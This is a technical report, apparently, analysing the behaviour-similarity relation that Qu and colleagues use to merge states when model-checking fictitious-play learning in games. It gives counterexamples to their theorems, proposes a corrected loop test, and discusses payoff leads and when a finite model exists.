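Condition 6.1 concerns the direction in which a player is drifting. Suppose a player with three actions is choosing action 1 in both states, but the latest observation favoured action 2 in one state and action 3 in the other. If the opponents carry on as they are, the player will eventually switch to action 2 from the first state and to action 3 from the second. Condition 6.1 keeps such states apart. (If every action lost expected reward in the last update, the condition compares the actions that lost least.)

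Condition 6.2 covers players who are repeating one joint action. Its inequality is easier to read after moving the terms around:

r₂(c) − r₂(a) ≥ r₁(c) − r₁(a).

The chosen action c must lead every other action by at least as much in the later state as in the earlier one. Otherwise, some action b might be close behind c in s₂ but not in s₁, and the player might switch to b from s₂ and to something else from s₁. Qu and colleagues at one point describe the lead as smaller in the later state, but their inequality and the rest of their argument require it to be larger. Under the alternative in 6.2, a player is exempt if its action is already the best reply to what the opponents are doing, since repeating the same play can only confirm that choice. In Shapley's game, where the players repeat each joint action in ever longer runs, the lead of one player's chosen action over another action shrinks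 throughout a run, so the condition fails, as it should.

Condition 6.3 deals with loops. Suppose the players start in s₁ and, after n moves, reach s₂ with the same joint strategy they had in s₁. They may repeat this loop forever or leave it on the next lap. The program applies the n joint actions that led from s₁ to s₂ again, starting from s₂. After each step, best response must produce the same joint strategy as it did on the first lap, and the rewards must change in the required direction.

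Temporary loops are a danger here, and they do occur. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) constructs a game in which two players alternate between mismatched versions of one action for 2 rounds, then do the same with a second action for 14 rounds and a third for 74. Each spell lasts about five times as long as the one before.

If s₂ directly follows s₁, the players have chosen the same joint action in both, and condition 6.4 requires that no player's chosen action has become less attractive. This prevents the program from mistaking the states before a switch for an equilibrium. After the 0.01 opening, for example, the players choose (b1, a2) twice, but player 1's expected reward from b1 drops from 0.7555 to 0.5037 between the two states, so the program keeps both.

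As printed, conditions 6.3 and 6.4 conflict. Condition 6.3 applies to every path with n ≥ 1, so it also covers direct successors, and for fictitious play it forbids rising rewards. But rewards keep rising on a path that has locked into an equilibrium, so 6.3 would block the merges that 6.4 is meant to allow. In their proof, Qu and colleagues use 6.1, 6.2 and 6.4 for direct successors and 6.3 only for longer loops, so 6.3 must be meant for n ≥ 2.

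The last condition, 6.5, covers states on different branches. The lottery in the first round can give a player an action that is not a best response, and that player may then switch earlier or later than the others. Two states can therefore have the same current joint action but differ in which player will switch next. Qu and colleagues compare the predecessors' strategies to filter out such cases. They also require the chosen action to be at least as attractive in the later state.

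For the discounted variants, the relation also requires every unchosen action to have a strictly higher expected reward in s₂. The paper's reason is that the learning rate under these rules does not depend on the number of rounds played. In the coordination game, the expected rewards of a player's two actions always add up to 1, so if one is at least as high as before, the other cannot be higher. The program can therefore never merge states from different branches of this game under geometric or adaptive fictitious play.

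### How the program builds the model

The exploration algorithm is a breadth-first search, which finishes all the states of one round before starting the next. It uses two queues, one for the states of the current round and one for their successors.

1. Put the initial learning state in the first queue.
2. Take a state s from the first queue. For each joint action that has nonzero probability in s, update the players' weights as if they had just played it, and compute their new beliefs.
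3. Work out the joint strategy that follows from these beliefs. The strategy and the updated parameters together form a candidate state.
4. Compare the candidate with the states already kept, beginning with the most recent and working back as far as the first one after the initial state. Stop at the first kept state that is behaviour similar to the candidate.
5. If there is such a state, draw the edge from s to it and discard the candidate. If not, keep the candidate, draw the edge to it and put it in the second queue.
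6. When the first queue is empty, add one to the depth, move the contents of the second queue into the first, and continue from step 2.

The program searches round by round, so every kept state comes from the same round as the candidate or an earlier one, and the definition's condition t₁ ≤ t₂ holds automatically. The edge keeps the probability of the joint action that produced the candidate, whether it leads to a new state or back to an old one.

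The printed pseudocode at this point sets an edge's probability where it should add to it. If two joint actions from one state led to candidates that both matched the same kept state, the second probability would overwrite the first, and the outgoing probabilities would no longer add up to 1. This does not happen in the coordination game, because the four openings lead to four different joint strategies.

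The search ends when no states are waiting or when it reaches a depth limit set by the user. If it reaches the limit, the program gives every waiting state an edge with probability 1 to a special termination state, which leads only to itself. With a limit of two rounds, the two equilibrium branches of the coordination game would be closed, with a combined probability of 0.18, and the remaining 0.82 would go to the termination state. This 0.82 is the share of the players' behaviour that the search has left unresolved.

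A low limit on the number of rounds can cause the search to miss an equilibrium. Qu and colleagues studied a coordination game with 20 actions per player. From some starting weights, the players alternate between two joint actions for more than 500 rounds before settling into an equilibrium. A search of 100 rounds found no final component for this case, but a search of 3,000 rounds found the equilibrium.

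### Closing the alternation into a loop

The 0.81 branch of the coordination game illustrates the relation. We label its states y₁, x₂, y₃, x₄ and so on, where the number counts the rounds already played and the letter matches the class in the earlier quotient. Player 1's expected rewards are as follows.

| State | Reward from b1 | Reward from b2 | Players are about to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.2555 | 0.7445 | (b2, a1) |
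| x₂ | 0.5037 | 0.4963 | (b1, a2) |
| y₃ | 0.3778 | 0.6222 | (b2, a1) |
| x₄ | 0.5022 | 0.4978 | (b1, a2) |
| y₅ | 0.4185 | 0.5815 | (b2, a1) |

Player 2's rewards from a2 and a1 are the same numbers in the same order, so it is enough to check player 1.

The program keeps y₁ after the first round and x₂ after the second. It then generates y₃, which has the same joint strategy as y₁. Action b2 gained 0.2555 in the update that produced y₁ and about 0.126 in the update that produced y₃. It rose most in both updates, so condition 6.1 holds. Condition 6.2 does not apply, because the players were not repeating themselves. Condition 6.3 applies because a two-step path leads from y₁ to y₃. The joint actions on that path are (b2, a1) and (b1, a2). They lead from y₁ to x₂ and then y₃, and from y₃ to x₄ and then y₅. The strategies agree at both steps.

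One index in the definition's condition on rewards needs correcting. As printed, 6.3 takes every reward from s₁ and s₂ themselves, even for actions that the players choose some steps later. It would compare what player 1 expects from b1 in y₁ with what the same player expects from b1 in y₃, although b1 is not played until the next step. That reward has gone up from 0.2555 to 0.3778, so the test fails. It also fails for every other pair of states in the alternation. Player 1's two rewards add up to 1, so if neither may be higher in the later state, both must stay the same, and in the alternation they never do. Read literally, the definition would make the program run forever on the example that motivated the relation.

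The time index must therefore move along the path. The program then compares the reward at each step of the first lap with the reward at the same step of the second. The reward of the chosen action b1 falls from 0.5037 at x₂ to 0.5022 at x₄, and that of b2 falls from 0.6222 at y₃ to 0.5815 at y₅. Neither reward rises, so y₁ ⪯ y₃. The program discards y₃ and draws the edge from x₂ back to y₁. This turns an infinite branch into a loop of two states, which is a BSCC.

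The equilibrium branches close even sooner. After the opening (b1, a1), each player's expected reward from the chosen action rises from one state to the next, so condition 6.4 holds. Condition 6.2 does not apply to this first comparison because the earlier state's predecessor is the opening lottery. The program gives the earlier state an edge to itself.

In the 0.01 branch, the relation is stricter than it needs to be because its conditions depend on how the players reached a state as well as on the state itself. The branch's first state, z₁, has the same joint strategy as x₂, but condition 6.5 prevents a merge because z₁ follows the opening lottery and x₂ follows (b2, a1). The successor of z₁ has the same weights and strategy as x₂, but the program does not merge these two either. The reward of b1 has just risen in x₂ and just fallen in the successor, so the pair fails condition 6.1.

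If the program traces paths through the states it has kept, it produces nine states and gives the 0.01 branch a separate two-state loop. The bisimulation quotient has six states. The probabilities are still correct, because 0.81 and 0.01 add up to 0.82. Checking for identical learning states before the similarity test would remove the three extra states.

### Why the rewards are ordered and not equal

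It would be simpler to require equal expected rewards, but then the program would hardly merge anything. Take the path that has locked into (b1, a1). After t rounds, b1 leads b2 in player 1's expected rewards by

(t + 0.022) / (t + 1),

which is 0.511 after one round, 0.674 after two and 0.7555 after three. The lead keeps growing towards 1, so no two states on the path have equal rewards. An order allows for this growth. It also makes use of the direction of change, because a growing lead suggests that the players will stay where they are and a shrinking one suggests a coming switch.

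In a loop under fictitious play, the reward of the chosen action must fall from lap to lap. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium* that the shrinking step size slows the process down. If an opponent plays some action in m of the N rounds of a loop, a player's belief in that action settles at m/N, and the swings around this value die out. In the alternation that value is one half, and the chosen action is always the better of the two, so its reward must fall to one half. A reward that rose from lap to lap would suggest that the beliefs had not settled and that the loop might break.

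Under geometric fictitious play the swings persist, and the chosen action's reward settles above m/N, at a level that depends on α (0.526 in the earlier example with α = 0.1). Qu and colleagues expect the rewards to rise towards such a limit in smaller and smaller steps, so they reverse the inequality for geometric and adaptive fictitious play.

This holds for only one of the two actions. After the opening (b1, a2) with α = 0.1, player 1's reward from b1 rises each time the player chooses b1, but the reward from b2 falls towards the same limit, from 0.540 to 0.537 to 0.535. Because one reward always rises while the other falls, the test fails every time round the loop, and reversing the inequality would not help. In exact arithmetic, the program could never close this loop.

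Yet Qu and colleagues report that their tool finds the cycle under all three learning rules. Rounding may explain this. After about 300 rounds at α = 0.1, the changes become too small for an ordinary 64-bit number to register, and the program would then treat the rewards as equal. If that happened, the loop closed because of the computer's limited precision and not because of the condition.

### Which learning rules the relation covers

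Qu and colleagues state the conditions for ordinary, geometric and adaptive forgetting factor fictitious play. In their conclusion they claim that the relation also works for any myopic algorithm and for any form of fictitious play that estimates the opponents' strategies without randomisation, but they do not give conditions for these wider classes.

| Learning rule | Used with the relation in | Status in the 2016 preprint |
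|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 2014, 2015, 2016 | conditions given |
| Geometric fictitious play | 2014, 2015, 2016 | conditions given |
| Adaptive forgetting factor fictitious play | 2014, 2016 | conditions given |
| Regret matching, spatial adaptive play | 2015 | covered by the general claim about myopic rules |
| Kalman-filter fictitious play | 2014 | left open |
| Particle-filter fictitious play | 2014 | left open |

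Smyrnakis and colleagues call a rule myopic if it uses only the opponents' actions in the previous round. In 2015 they classified regret matching and spatial adaptive play as myopic. If every player follows such a rule, the number of learning states is finite, and the program only needs to merge identical ones. The claim matters more for mixed teams, where one player's weights keep growing while another reacts only to the last round. Regret matching in its usual form also keeps a running record of how much better each action would have done in the past. That record can keep changing, like the weights in fictitious play, and would need its own conditions.

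In the two filter variants, the player treats the opponent's strategy as a hidden quantity that changes over time and tries to predict it. A particle filter uses many random samples to do this. An extended Kalman filter keeps one estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and corrects both after each observation. *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams* (Smyrnakis and Veres, 2016) uses the Kalman filter because particle filters take too much computing time for tasks such as coordinating many drones.

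Qu and colleagues say they exclude both variants because these use randomisation to predict the other players' strategies. This is true of particle filters, but the standard Kalman update involves no random sampling. A more likely obstacle for Kalman filters is that the proof treats beliefs as weighted averages of past actions, which a Kalman filter's predictions generally are not.

The exclusion also casts doubt on an earlier result. In 2014, Smyrnakis and colleagues applied their framework to both filter variants and reported that the Kalman version was the best of five learning rules in the small coordination game. Two years later, the preprint listed defining the relation for these two variants as a challenge for future work.

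## Whether behaviour similarity justifies merging states

Behaviour similarity would be a safe basis for merging if the successors of similar states were always similar too. Qu and colleagues instead try to prove that two behaviour-similar states lead to the same final behaviour. This is their main result, Theorem 2, and they support it with a theorem about equilibria and two lemmas about expected rewards. Much of the argument holds for two players who repeat a single joint action. The part about loops does not hold, and adding one action to the coordination game makes the program report a permanent failure when the players in fact learn to coordinate.

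### Theorem 1: players stay in an equilibrium

Qu and colleagues argue by contradiction for Theorem 1, "A Nash equilibrium is a BSCC." If a state whose joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium were not in a BSCC, the process would move on to a new state with a new joint strategy. Some player would therefore have deviated, which no player does in an equilibrium.

The theorem is false if read literally, because the full process of fictitious play has no BSCC. The mistake is to infer a new joint strategy from a new state, since the weights can change while the strategy stays the same. Qu and colleagues need the result about actions mentioned earlier, that players who choose a pure equilibrium go on choosing it.

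Ozdaglar (2005), in *Learning in Games*, proves this in a few lines for two players and a strict equilibrium. When the opponent plays s, the player's new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and certainty that the opponent plays s. Let r(a) be the expected reward of action a under the old belief, r(a, s) its reward against s, and α the step size. The new expected reward is

r′(a) = (1 − α) r(a) + α r(a, s).

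The action the player has just chosen maximises the first term, because it was a best response to the old belief. It also maximises the second, because the players are in an equilibrium. So it maximises the sum, and the player chooses it again.

If ties are broken in a fixed order, the argument also covers equilibria that are not strict. Any action that ties with the chosen one in the sum must also tie with it in both terms, and it has already lost that tie-break once.

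The opening lottery is an exception, because it can produce an equilibrium that is not a best response to any player's beliefs. Suppose (b1, a1) gives both players 3 instead of 1, the starting weights are as before, and the lottery produces (b2, a2). Player 1 now expects 0.7665 from b1 and 0.7445 from b2, so leaves the strict equilibrium (b2, a2) after one round.

### Three or more players

Ozdaglar's equation works because expected reward is linear in the player's belief. Qu and colleagues use this linearity throughout their proof, for any number of players. But with three or more players, their formula for expected reward multiplies the beliefs about separate opponents, so it is not linear when more than one of those beliefs changes.

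Here is a case where that matters. Player 1 chooses between x and y. Action y always pays 0, while x pays 1 if players 2 and 3 choose the same action and −2 if they choose different ones. Players 2 and 3 each have a dominant action, which they play in every round. If player 1 thinks that each of them plays it with probability p, independently of the other, then x has an expected reward of

p² + (1 − p)² − 4p(1 − p) = 1 − 6p(1 − p).

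Let player 1 start with p = 0.1 and weights that add up to 1.

| Rounds played | p | Expected reward of x | Player 1's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.460 | x |
| 1 | 0.550 | −0.485 | y |
| 2 | 0.700 | −0.260 | y |
| 3 | 0.775 | −0.046 | y |
| 4 | 0.820 | 0.114 | x |

The players start in a strict equilibrium, and player 1 leaves it for three rounds before coming back. Action x is the best response at the start and in the limit, but not in between.

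The problem disappears if player 1 counts what the other two do jointly. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* notes that with more than two players, fictitious play has to specify which kind of belief the players hold, and the choice can affect what they do. Fudenberg and Kreps add a third player to the battle of the sexes mentioned earlier. The other two always play one of two cells on the diagonal, one cell two thirds of the time and the other one third. The third player's best action depends on whether the probability of the diagonal is at least 2/3. Counting jointly gives a probability of 1 and counting separately gives 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, so the two ways of counting lead the third player to different actions.

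With only two players there is one opponent, nothing to multiply, and expected reward is linear.

### The two lemmas

By Lemma 1, after a player sees one of the opponent's actions, the player's beliefs in all the other actions keep their order. This is true, because the update multiplies each of those beliefs by the same factor. But the lemma is about the order of the opponent's actions, and in the proof of Theorem 2, Qu and colleagues use it as though it were about the order of the player's own actions by expected reward, which can change in any round.

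According to Lemma 2, if the players repeat a joint action, then at every update the expected reward of a player's best response to it rises by more than that of any other action of that player.

This fails even with two players. Let x have payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4 against the opponent's first and second actions, and let y have payoffs of 0.5 and −0.5. The player starts with a weight of one half on each of x and y, and the opponent keeps playing the first action.

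| Rounds played | Belief in the first action | Reward of x | Reward of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.567 | 0.333 |

Action y gains five times as much as x each time, although x is the best response to the first action and to every other belief. Action y never catches up because it starts much lower and approaches 0.5, while x approaches 0.6. This contradicts Qu and colleagues' reasoning that an action that rises faster must eventually overtake the other, which would mean x was not the best response.

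The lemma can be repaired using the lead of x over y, which is the difference between their expected rewards. By Ozdaglar's equation, each update moves the lead a fraction α of the way towards its value against the repeated action. So x gains on y exactly when its current lead is smaller than that value. This is always true when x is the only best response and is still behind y, so the lemma is correct for a player who has yet to switch from y to x.

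It still does not show which of several trailing actions will overtake first, and condition 6.1 predicts this poorly. In the table above, y rises fastest, but the player never chooses it.

### Theorem 2, case by case

Qu and colleagues define BSCC actions as the joint actions that have positive probability somewhere in a BSCC. By Theorem 2, if s₁ ⪯ s₂ and the players can reach a set of BSCC actions from s₁, they will reach the same set from s₂. Since the full process has no BSCC, the theorem is best read as meaning that the players end up repeating the same joint actions from both states. They may take different numbers of rounds to get there, so even a correct theorem would preserve only final outcomes, not their timing.

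**Case 1.** No path leads from s₁ to s₂, and the players repeat one joint action for ever from s₁. Fudenberg and Kreps prove that a joint action repeated for ever must be a Nash equilibrium. The players choose the same joint action in s₂, so by Ozdaglar's argument they repeat it from there too. This case holds for two players and requires only equal strategies.

**Case 2.** No path leads from s₁ to s₂, and the players will eventually change their current joint action. Qu and colleagues argue that the players will all switch to their next best responses "simultaneously", so the same sequence of joint actions follows from both states. They rely on condition 6.5 to exclude the exceptions that the opening lottery causes.

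However, players can get out of step without any lottery. While a joint action repeats, each player has a margin, which is the lead of the chosen action multiplied by the total weight. In the coordination game, every mismatched round takes 1 off each player's margin, and a player switches when it drops below zero. Compare two states in which the players are in the middle of repeating (b1, a2):

| | Total weight | Player 1's margin | Player 2's margin | Who switches first | Where they end up |
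|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | 10 | 2.3 | 4.1 | player 1, after 3 rounds | (b2, a2) |
| Later state | 12 | 8.3 | 6.1 | player 2, after 7 rounds | (b1, a1) |

The leads grow from 0.23 and 0.41 to 0.69 and 0.51, so conditions 6.1, 6.2 and 6.5 all hold, but the players end up in different equilibria. The tool would not make this mistake in this small game, because no single starting point leads to both states. But the proof of Case 2 relies only on the conditions, which do not imply its conclusion.

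**Case 3.** State s₂ directly follows s₁. This is the best part of the proof. Condition 6.2 requires either that the chosen action's lead over each unchosen action did not shrink in the last update, or that the chosen action is already the best reply to the opponent's play. A lead that did not shrink is no larger than the value it is moving towards, so it will never shrink while the players repeat the same joint action. Either way, the players repeat the joint action forever, and the merge is correct.

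However, 6.2 only applies if the predecessors of both states also had the same joint strategy, so it does not apply the first time the players repeat a joint strategy. Suppose player 1 can choose b, which yields 1 against a1 and 0 against a2, or c, which always yields 0.75. Player 2 gets 1 from a1 and 0 from a2, and so plays a1. Player 1 starts with a weight of 0.1 on a1 and 0.9 on a2. Player 1's belief in a1 rises to 0.55 after one round, 0.70 after two and 0.775 after three, so player 1 chooses c in the first three rounds and b from the fourth round on.

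But the states after rounds 1 and 2 pass the test. Action b rose most in both updates, as 6.1 requires, and the reward of c has not fallen, as 6.4 requires. The program therefore draws an edge from the first of these states to itself and reports that the players will play (c, a1) for ever, although (c, a1) is not an equilibrium. Applying 6.2 to every pair of direct successors would fix this.

**Case 4.** Other states lie between s₁ and s₂. For fictitious play, the proof relies on the reasoning behind condition 6.3, that a loop breaks if a reward rises from lap to lap and otherwise lasts.

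Neither conclusion is right. Rewards can rise in a permanent loop. Suppose player 2 has a third action in the coordination game, a3, that gives no reward to either player, and player 1 starts with weights of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41 on a1, a2 and a3. After the opening (b1, a2), the players alternate forever, as before. But as the weight on a3 falls, player 1's expected reward from b1 rises from 0.433 to 0.460 to 0.471 on successive passes through the loop. The program rejects every possible merge and keeps exploring, which wastes time but produces no wrong answers. Errors occur when rewards fall and the loop breaks anyway.

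### Why the same ending does not justify a loop

In Cases 3 and 4, s₂ lies on the path from s₁. Everything is deterministic after the first round, so the future of s₂ is the rest of the future of s₁, and the players end up repeating the same behaviour from both states. Theorem 2 is therefore trivially true in these cases, and would be true of any two states on the path, whether or not they are similar.

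After comparing the two futures, the program redirects the edge to s₁, so the players in the merged model repeat the stretch from s₁ to s₂ endlessly and never reach anything after it. Justifying this requires showing that the stretch really does repeat, which a shared ending does not show.

In this counterexample, constructed for this report, the gap produces a false result. Player 1 has a third action in the coordination game, c, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0.5015 whatever player 2 does. When player 1 plays c, player 2 receives 0 for playing a1 and 1 for playing a2.

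| | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| b2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| c | 0.5015, 0 | 0.5015, 1 |

Player 1 starts with weights of 0.511 on a1 and 0.489 on a2. Player 2 starts with 0.489 on b1, 0.506 on b2 and 0.005 on c. For player 2, a2 is the right reply to both b2 and c, so the expected reward of a2 is the sum of player 2's beliefs in b2 and c. Play opens with (b1, a2). The learning state after t rounds is qₜ.

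| State | b1 | b2 | c | a1 | a2 | Players are about to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 0.2555 | 0.7445 | 0.5015 | 0.7445 | 0.2555 | (b2, a1) |
| q₂ | 0.5037 | 0.4963 | 0.5015 | 0.4963 | 0.5037 | (b1, a2) |
| q₃ | 0.3778 | 0.6222 | 0.5015 | 0.6222 | 0.3778 | (b2, a1) |
| q₄ | 0.5022 | 0.4978 | 0.5015 | 0.4978 | 0.5022 | (b1, a2) |
| q₅ | 0.4185 | 0.5815 | 0.5015 | 0.5815 | 0.4185 | (b2, a1) |
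| q₆ | 0.5016 | 0.4984 | 0.5015 | 0.4984 | 0.5016 | (b1, a2) |
| q₇ | 0.4389 | 0.5611 | 0.5015 | 0.5611 | 0.4389 | (b2, a1) |
| q₈ | 0.5012 | 0.4988 | 0.5015 | 0.4988 | 0.5012 | (c, a2) |
| q₉ | 0.4511 | 0.5489 | 0.5015 | 0.4489 | 0.5511 | (b2, a2) |

When the program generates q₃, it compares it with q₁. The joint strategies are equal. In both updates, the action that rose most was b2 for player 1 and a1 for player 2. Condition 6.2 does not apply. To check condition 6.3, with its time index corrected as in the previous section, the program replays the two steps from q₃ and gets the same joint strategies as on the first lap. The reward of b1 has fallen from 0.5037 to 0.5022 and that of b2 from 0.6222 to 0.5815, and player 2's rewards have fallen by the same amounts. So q₁ ⪯ q₃. The program redirects the edge leaving q₂ so that it leads to q₁, and reports a BSCC in which both players earn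 nothing for ever.

In the real process, the alternation ends. After an even number of rounds t, the reward of b1 is 1/2 + 0.011/(t + 1), which first drops below 0.5015 at t = 8, so player 1 plays c in round 9. Player 2 plays a2 in that round, which makes b2 player 1's best choice for round 10. Player 2 plays a2 again in round 10 because it has just seen c. From then on, they play the strict equilibrium (b2, a2) and each earns 1 per round.

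If the first round is a lottery with τ = 0.01, play takes this branch, opening with (b1, a2), about 60 per cent of the time. The other five openings all end in coordination as well, so the true probability that the players end up coordinating permanently is 1. The merged model gives a probability of at least 0.60 that they never do.

Theorem 2 holds in this example, since play from both q₁ and q₃ ends in (b2, a2), but the transfer condition fails. By the same checks as before, q₃ ⪯ q₅. Their successors, q₄ and q₆, are not related, because two steps after q₄ the players are about to play (b1, a2) and two steps after q₆ they are about to play (c, a2). Replaying more laps would not be a general solution, because if c's payoff were 0.50001, the players would alternate for 1,100 rounds before player 1 tried c.

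People who verify real-time systems know this kind of error well. They use timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks, and their tools group the possible clock readings into sets called zones. If one zone contains another, every run possible from the smaller is also possible from the larger. A tool can therefore explore only the larger zone when checking whether a state is reachable, but this shortcut is not safe for checking whether something happens infinitely often. *Certifying Emptiness of Timed Büchi Automata* (Wimmer, Herbreteau and van de Pol, 2020) gives a small automaton where replacing the smaller zone with the larger creates a cycle that no real run follows.

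According to *Zone-based verification of timed automata* (2022), the usual remedy is to require the relation in both directions, which results in many more zones. Even the one-way relation on zones has a transfer property that behaviour similarity lacks. The larger zone can match every step of the smaller one, and their successors are again related.

### Checking a loop at both ends

With two players, there is a simple test that does justify the loop. Suppose that from s₁, where a player's weights add up to T, the players go through n joint actions, each of them a best response to their beliefs at the time. Consider the point j rounds into this loop. Let β be the player's belief there on the first lap, and let f be the opponent's action frequencies over the n rounds. If the players have repeated the loop k times, the belief at the same point is

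((T + j) β + k n f) / (T + j + k n).

This is a weighted average of β and f, and the weight on f grows with every lap, so the belief at that point in the loop moves in a straight line from β towards f.

The beliefs for which an action is a best response form a convex set. If the action does at least as well as every alternative under two beliefs, linearity means that it also does so under any average of the two. So an action that is a best response at β and at f is a best response on every lap. This holds even with ties, for the reason given under Theorem 1. But if some alternative is strictly better at f, it will be better once the belief gets close enough to f, and the loop will break.

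**Under fictitious play with two players, a loop that the players have completed once repeats forever exactly when its action frequencies form a Nash equilibrium.** The first lap already determines what happens at β, so the only remaining condition is that each action a player uses in the loop is a best response to the opponent's frequencies, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps prove one direction of this result more generally, showing that whenever the frequencies of play converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium.

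The test gives the right result in all the examples. In the original coordination game, each player uses both actions half the time, each action yields an expected payoff of one half against that mixture, and the loop is permanent. With c added, c yields 0.5015 against the same mixture, so the program can reject the loop after a single lap. The program can also reject (c, a1) in the example under Case 3 because b yields 1 against a1. It accepts the loop in the game with a3 because the test does not depend on whether rewards are rising or falling.

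The comparison at f must allow ties. In the original alternation the chosen action is strictly better on every lap, but its advantage shrinks to zero in the limit, so a test requiring a strict advantage at f would reject a genuine loop. *Geometric Nontermination Arguments* (Leike and Heizmann, 2016) describes the same subtlety in ordinary programs. To prove that a program loop with linear conditions never ends, it checks the loop's first pass and the direction in which the variables then move. One of its examples is a loop that halves a number while the number is positive. The loop runs for ever, although the limit, zero, violates the condition for continuing.

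Once a loop has passed, the program can safely relate each state in it to the state n rounds later. Both states have the same joint strategy, and their successors are also n rounds apart in the same loop, so the transfer condition holds. The merged model then gives exact answers about joint actions and payoffs, including their timing.

### Other learning rules, and what the test repairs

The test also works for geometric fictitious play, with a different limit. Each lap multiplies the distance between the belief and its limit by (1 − α)^n, so the belief again moves along a straight segment, but the limit now depends on the position in the loop. In the alternation with α = 0.1, the chosen action's limit is 0.526, which is more than 0.5015. The alternation is therefore permanent in the game with c, whereas under ordinary fictitious play it breaks after eight rounds. Its frequencies are not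 a Nash equilibrium, so the part of the result about Nash equilibrium is specific to ordinary fictitious play.

Under adaptive forgetting, the factor λ can change on every lap and the belief need not stay on one segment, so one would first have to show that λ settles down. With three or more players, the test fails if the players treat their opponents as independent. This is because an action can be the best response at both ends of the segment but not in the middle, as x was in the game with x and y.

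Qu and colleagues came close to this test. They knew from their 20-action game that loops can be temporary. They replayed the loop in Condition 6.3 and worked out the limiting frequencies in the proof of Case 4, but they checked only whether the rewards of the actions in the loop were rising or falling. Comparing the rewards of all actions at the limit, including actions nobody has used yet, would have detected c.

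The test can replace conditions 6.1 to 6.4 for two states on the same path. It also solves a problem with the original conditions, which never close the alternation under geometric fictitious play in exact arithmetic. The test does not fix Case 2 for states on different branches, but the program does not need to merge those states by similarity. Only the first round is random, so the program can close each branch separately and merge across branches only when two learning states are identical.

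A loop of several joint actions should rarely pass the test, because its frequencies have to match a mixed equilibrium exactly. If the payoff for (b1, a1) were 1.001 instead of 1, b1 would have an expected payoff of 0.5005 against an even mixture and b2 only 0.5, so the alternation would eventually break. Such loops should pass even less often in larger games. *Fictitious Play in 3×3 games* (2009) proves that, for almost all payoffs, no open set of starting points leads to cyclic play that converges to a mixed equilibrium, unless both players use at most two actions. Most loops that pass in larger games will therefore be a single joint action repeated in a pure equilibrium.

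## When a learning process has a finite model

The loop test determines whether a loop lasts once the players have completed it. Some learning processes never settle into a loop, and these have no exact finite model, whatever relation a program uses to merge states. The difference between processes that settle into a loop and those that don't is easiest to see if we track payoffs instead of beliefs.

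### Payoff leads

A player's payoff lead of action a over action a′ is

L(a, a′) = Σ κ(s) (r(a, s) − r(a′, s)),

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions s, κ(s) is the weight on s, and r(a, s) is the player's reward. It is the difference between what the two actions would have earned in total against the opponent's past play, with the starting weights counted as a round zero. Dividing a lead by the total weight gives the difference in expected rewards, which has the same sign, so the leads determine the best response. (The margins in Case 2 of Theorem 2 were payoff leads.)

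Beliefs change less with every round, but whenever the opponent plays s, the lead of a over a′ changes by the same amount, r(a, s) − r(a′, s). So if two learning states have equal leads, the players choose the same joint action in both, and the leads in the two successor states are also equal. This satisfies the transfer condition, so the two states are bisimilar when the labels are joint actions. The total weight, which kept learning states from ever recurring, no longer has to be tracked. With three or more players, the argument requires each player to count the other players' joint actions.

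In the coordination game, each player has one lead. The table gives player 1's lead of b1 over b2 and player 2's lead of a1 over a2, starting after the first round.

| Opening | Player 1's lead | Player 2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| (b1, a2) | −0.978, 0.022, −0.978, … | 0.978, −0.022, 0.978, … |
| (b2, a1) | 1.022, 0.022, −0.978, 0.022, … | −1.022, −0.022, 0.978, −0.022, … |
| (b1, a1) | 1.022, 2.022, 3.022, … | 0.978, 1.978, 2.978, … |
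| (b2, a2) | −0.978, −1.978, −2.978, … | −1.022, −2.022, −3.022, … |

A program that stored leads instead of weights would close the alternation into a loop after two rounds just by checking whether two states are equal. It would not need the conditions on rising and falling rewards, and the 0.01 branch would join the same loop.

### Bounded leads and rational payoffs

Suppose every payoff is a whole multiple of 1/q. Such a q always exists if the payoffs are rational. Each lead then equals its starting value plus a whole multiple of 1/q, so it stays on a grid with spacing 1/q. The starting weights can be any real numbers, since they only shift the grid. If every lead stays between −B and B, each has at most 2Bq + 1 possible values, and d leads have at most (2Bq + 1)^d combinations of values.

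After the opening lottery, each combination determines the next one. The players must therefore return to an earlier combination and then repeat the same block of joint actions for ever, so play is eventually periodic.

A finite model can still be large. The rewards in the 20-action game that Qu and colleagues studied include 0.95594 and 1.2099, so its grid has steps of 0.00001. A single lead that stays between −1 and 1 could take about 200,000 values.

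Without rational payoffs, bounded leads are not enough to guarantee a finite model. Consider a battle of the sexes in which both players earn nothing if they mismatch. If both choose action 1, player 1 gets √2 and player 2 gets 1, and if both choose action 2, these rewards are swapped. All starting weights are one half. Player 1's lead of b1 is then 0.207 and player 2's lead of a1 is −0.207, so they play (b1, a2). This lowers player 1's lead by 1 and raises player 2's by 1. A round of (b2, a1) raises player 1's lead by √2 and lowers player 2's by √2. The two leads are always exact opposites, so the players mismatch in every round, and player 1's lead stays between −1 and √2.

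For the lead to stay in that range, the falls of 1 and the rises of √2 must balance in the long run, so b1 must be played in a share 2 − √2, or about 0.586, of all rounds. This share is irrational, which is impossible in eventually periodic play, so the players never settle into a repeating block. If we round √2 to 1.414, they do, but the block is 1,207 rounds long.

The grid argument does not cover geometric fictitious play either, because multiplying the old leads by 1 − α each round keeps them bounded but takes them off any fixed grid.

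### Recurrence and drift

On the two equilibrium branches the leads never return to an earlier value, yet each branch needs only one state. Both leads are already positive and every round of (b1, a1) adds 1 to each, so their size no longer matters. Here the model is finite because the players drift permanently towards one action, whereas the alternation is finite because the leads recur exactly. A program that tests only for equal leads detects the alternation but would never stop exploring the equilibrium branches, so it needs an extra rule that closes a branch when the current joint action can only strengthen every choice.

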